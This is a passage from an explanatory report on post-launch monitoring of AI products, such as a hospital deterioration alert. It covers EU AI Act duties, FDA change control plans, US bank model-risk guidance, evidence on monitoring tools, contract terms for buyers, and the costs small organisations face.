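Organisations also share little information, even when they have it. A model developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless those customers monitor their use and report back. Attendees saw few incentives to report incidents, and some did not know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Sharing can also be illegal, because activity logs may contain personal data, or it may break a promise of confidentiality to a business customer.

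The question of who should monitor remained open. Attendees asked who is responsible for repairing a problem and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They also pointed out that outside evaluations are often one-off, so they can't replace a permanent monitor.

These are opinions from people who chose to attend, recorded in notes rather than transcripts. They show which obstacles practitioners recognise, but not how often each leads to failure. Rao and colleagues focused on generative AI and did not test any monitoring method.

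### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly settles who has to monitor. It distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. In the hospital example, the product builder is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The provider of a high-risk system must have a post-market monitoring plan. For as long as the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

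The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about problems. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the authorities and stop using the system. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. It must also make sure that the inputs it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

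The duties therefore extend beyond the model. A provider that changes its prompts or data pipeline may need a new assessment if the change affects compliance and was not planned for in the first assessment. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act also requires the provider and most component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A new laboratory method, by contrast, does not modify the AI system, and noticing the change depends on the hospital's own monitoring.

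Most of this does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. An alert that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

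In practice, the duty of post-market monitoring should start when the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, although the duty itself was not postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and the duty to monitor is in the ninth. The general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, and until they apply, providers have no high-risk systems to monitor.

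Many products will never fall under these monitoring duties. An agent that only drafts notes, for example, may not count as high-risk, in which case neither the builder nor the hospital has these duties. The developer of a general-purpose model still has to give builders up-to-date documentation of what the model can and can't do.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. This is awkward for a model that needs regular retraining, so since late 2022 US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device.

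Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer describes in its plan the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow the maker of a deterioration alert to retrain it every year, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of cases stays above 80%.

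A plan can cover some changes around the model, such as accepting data from a new type of scanner. But it applies only to changes the manufacturer makes to its own device, not to changes a hospital makes to its laboratory, its wards or the number of nurses who answer pages. Separately, the hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This duty is of limited use for silent failures, because staff first have to suspect the device. Some software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device, so neither rule applies to it.

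In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how developers and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered drift, sources of data after launch, what should trigger a closer look, and how people's use of a device changes over time. Change control plans leave out most of these topics. The FDA presented the request as information gathering, not as a proposal for new requirements, so it gave hospitals and manufacturers no new duties.

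### Models in American banks

Bank regulators have dealt with similar problems for longer, because banks have used statistical models to grant credit for decades. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011.

A bank should monitor the models it uses, including those it has bought. Good practice includes naming the people responsible for each stage, keeping an inventory of models, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and checking whether changes in products, clients or markets have made a model unreliable. Experts with enough independence and standing to force a change should challenge the model. Even if a vendor refuses to reveal its code or data, the bank should check that the model is accurate and suits its purpose.

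The guidance covers some risks that lie outside the model itself. It treats the misuse of a sound model as a serious risk, and it warns about several models depending on the same data. But its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so code that converts units or fills in blanks is not a model in its own right. A bank should still look at the quality of the data that this code produces.

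The guidance also has little force, because supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, but in April the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including both of these, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

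In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", a new official term for AI. Its topics include who monitors a system, who is accountable for it, vendors, testing, and how the bank would contain and recover from a failure. The framework sets stricter controls where a failure could have worse consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

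The OCC's framework covers changes to prompts, tools and permissions much better than the April guidance does. But it is advice to examiners, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks. The reporter Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes how the states' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September, which examiners can choose to use.

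The broadest of these American rules is therefore the least binding, and the binding European rule has not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. For now, an organisation that wants the whole product monitored generally has to arrange it itself.

### How well monitoring has been evaluated

Whether it is worth arranging depends on whether monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues looked for evidence in 94 sources, of which 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The other 16 describe practices and problems. "Informal" here includes vendors' websites, blogs and preprints:

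| Evaluation reported | Academic sources | Informal sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

A third of the academic sources tested their approach in live use, compared with one of the 54 informal ones. This lack of live testing matters most for language models and agents, because 46 of the 50 sources on generative AI are informal and 33 are tool websites.

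Vendors often cite adoption figures instead. One claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another that it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. A third, Sentry, reports that engineers at one of its customers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster. That would be relevant evidence if Sentry explained how this was measured.

The methods in the 45 sources without an evaluation may still work. A vendor may have tested its product without publishing the results, or its website may describe a standard statistical test that other researchers have studied thoroughly. The count also depends on the search. Naveed and colleagues read only the first 200 Google results, left out some websites whose terms restricted research use, and did not grade the quality of what they included. They probably missed some live evaluations.

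The nine live evaluations also do not establish that monitoring prevents harm. Across all the evaluations, researchers mostly measured accuracy, speed and data quality, and rarely measured the effects on users or the business. Detecting a fault does not prevent harm if nobody acts on the alarm.

None of the 94 sources covers monitoring at all five layers of a production system, and only eight cover four. Some systems have fewer than five layers, however. The hospital's risk score, for example, has no agentic layer, so monitoring four would be complete coverage. Even with every layer monitored, the separate monitors for the data feed and the ward may both raise an alarm without anyone being able to tell that one fault caused both.

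The review found a mismatch of its own between the problems people report and those that tools address:

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between monitoring trade-offs | 19 | 9 |
| Recognising and measuring drift | 9 | 18 |
| Understanding and acting on a monitor's output | 8 | 30 |

Thirty-one sources reported difficulty locating a fault among connected parts, more than reported any other problem, but few offer direct help with it. The counts in the second column are generous because Naveed and colleagues included a source if it dealt with any aspect of a problem. Tool makers may concentrate on drift because a program that calculates a statistic is easier to sell than one that settles which department should respond to a problem.

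A buyer can get some evidence cheaply by adding known faults to a copy of the product. Naveed and colleagues recommend adding several faults at once and measuring whether the monitor finds the part responsible and how long that takes. If the monitor detects all of 20 faults, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true detection rate for such faults is at least 86%. If it detects all of five, that lower bound is only 55%. Both figures apply only to faults like the ones the buyer thought to add.

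It is harder to test whether monitoring improves outcomes. Serious faults are rare at any one hospital, so a trial would have to compare many hospitals with and without a monitor. It could measure how long each fault lasted before someone stopped it.

### What to require before adoption

Since the evidence for particular tools is thin, a buyer should first secure the conditions that any monitoring depends on. For the hospital alert, these might look as follows, again with invented figures:

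| Requirement | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Named owner | One senior nurse or doctor, with a deputy for nights and leave, who can switch the alert off without asking the vendor |
| Access to logs | The hospital can export every input, output, version and setting for 12 months, with an identifier for each request |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for planned changes to the model, prompts, tools, default settings or data formats; same-day notice of emergency repairs |
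| Stop thresholds | Investigate if 27 or fewer of 120 reviewed alerts are correct; stop if a key blood result is missing for more than half of patients |
| Tested fallback | Nurses have scored every patient by hand in a drill within the past six months |

The owner needs the authority to act as well as the title. A data scientist who sees the alert failing overnight but has to wait for a committee before acting can provide little protection.

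If the hospital keeps logs for twelve months, twice the minimum in the EU's AI Act, it can compare this winter with the last one. FAMOS, the monitoring service at two NHS Trusts, kept raw data for only 30 days, which proved too short. If the logs contain patient records, the hospital can keep them on its own computers and let the vendor's engineers examine them there.

The vendor and the hospital should notify each other of changes. The vendor can't otherwise know that the hospital is about to open a geriatric ward or change its creatinine test. But people can only give notice of changes they know they are making. For example, Anthropic could not have warned Claude Code users about the fault that deleted earlier reasoning, because its engineers did not know about it. So the hospital still has to rerun its own tests from time to time, even when the vendor reports no changes.

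It is best to agree on the stop thresholds before launch, because people who have spent a year defending the product may be reluctant to stop it. The contract should also not penalize the hospital for stopping the system, for example by charging for alerts while it is off.

### The burden on small organisations

Small hospitals have less money for all this. Attendees at the NIST workshops named the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff as barriers, and one said that monitoring has to become "cheap enough to be practical". Small buyers also have little power to negotiate, because a company with thousands of customers is unlikely to rewrite its contract for a clinic with 20 beds.

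Money would not completely solve the problem, because small organisations also have little data. At the invented hospital's rate, a 20-bed ward gets 2.7 alerts a day. The ward would need more than six weeks to collect the 120 alerts needed for a review, whereas the large hospital receives that many in a day.

Shared monitoring is a promising answer to both difficulties. Fifty such wards together receive 135 alerts a day and could split the cost of one team. They could share only summary results, as the trusts in the FAMOS trial did. A shared service is good at finding faults that affect every ward but can miss a fault at one ward, as the vendor with 200 hospitals would. Each ward should therefore keep the checks that need hardly any data, such as counting blanks and looking at the units.

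Another reply is to put more of the duty to monitor on vendors, as the AI Act does. A vendor can build one monitor for all its customers and repair a fault for everyone at once. But it has an interest in finding that its product works, and it can't see outcomes unless customers report them. It would make sense to require vendors to supply the logs, the notices and a basic monitor, and to have the customer or an independent service judge whether the product works.

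Regulators can also ask less of small organisations, as the bank guidance does with its $30 billion threshold. That limits the paperwork, but size is a poor measure of danger, because a patient whom the alert misses can be harmed as badly in a small hospital as in a large one. The OCC's approach of looking at the consequences of failure seems fairer. A clinic that uses AI to draft appointment letters could manage with a named owner and a way to switch the AI off. But the clinic has a good reason not to buy an alert that decides which patients a nurse sees first if neither the vendor nor a shared service will help to monitor it.
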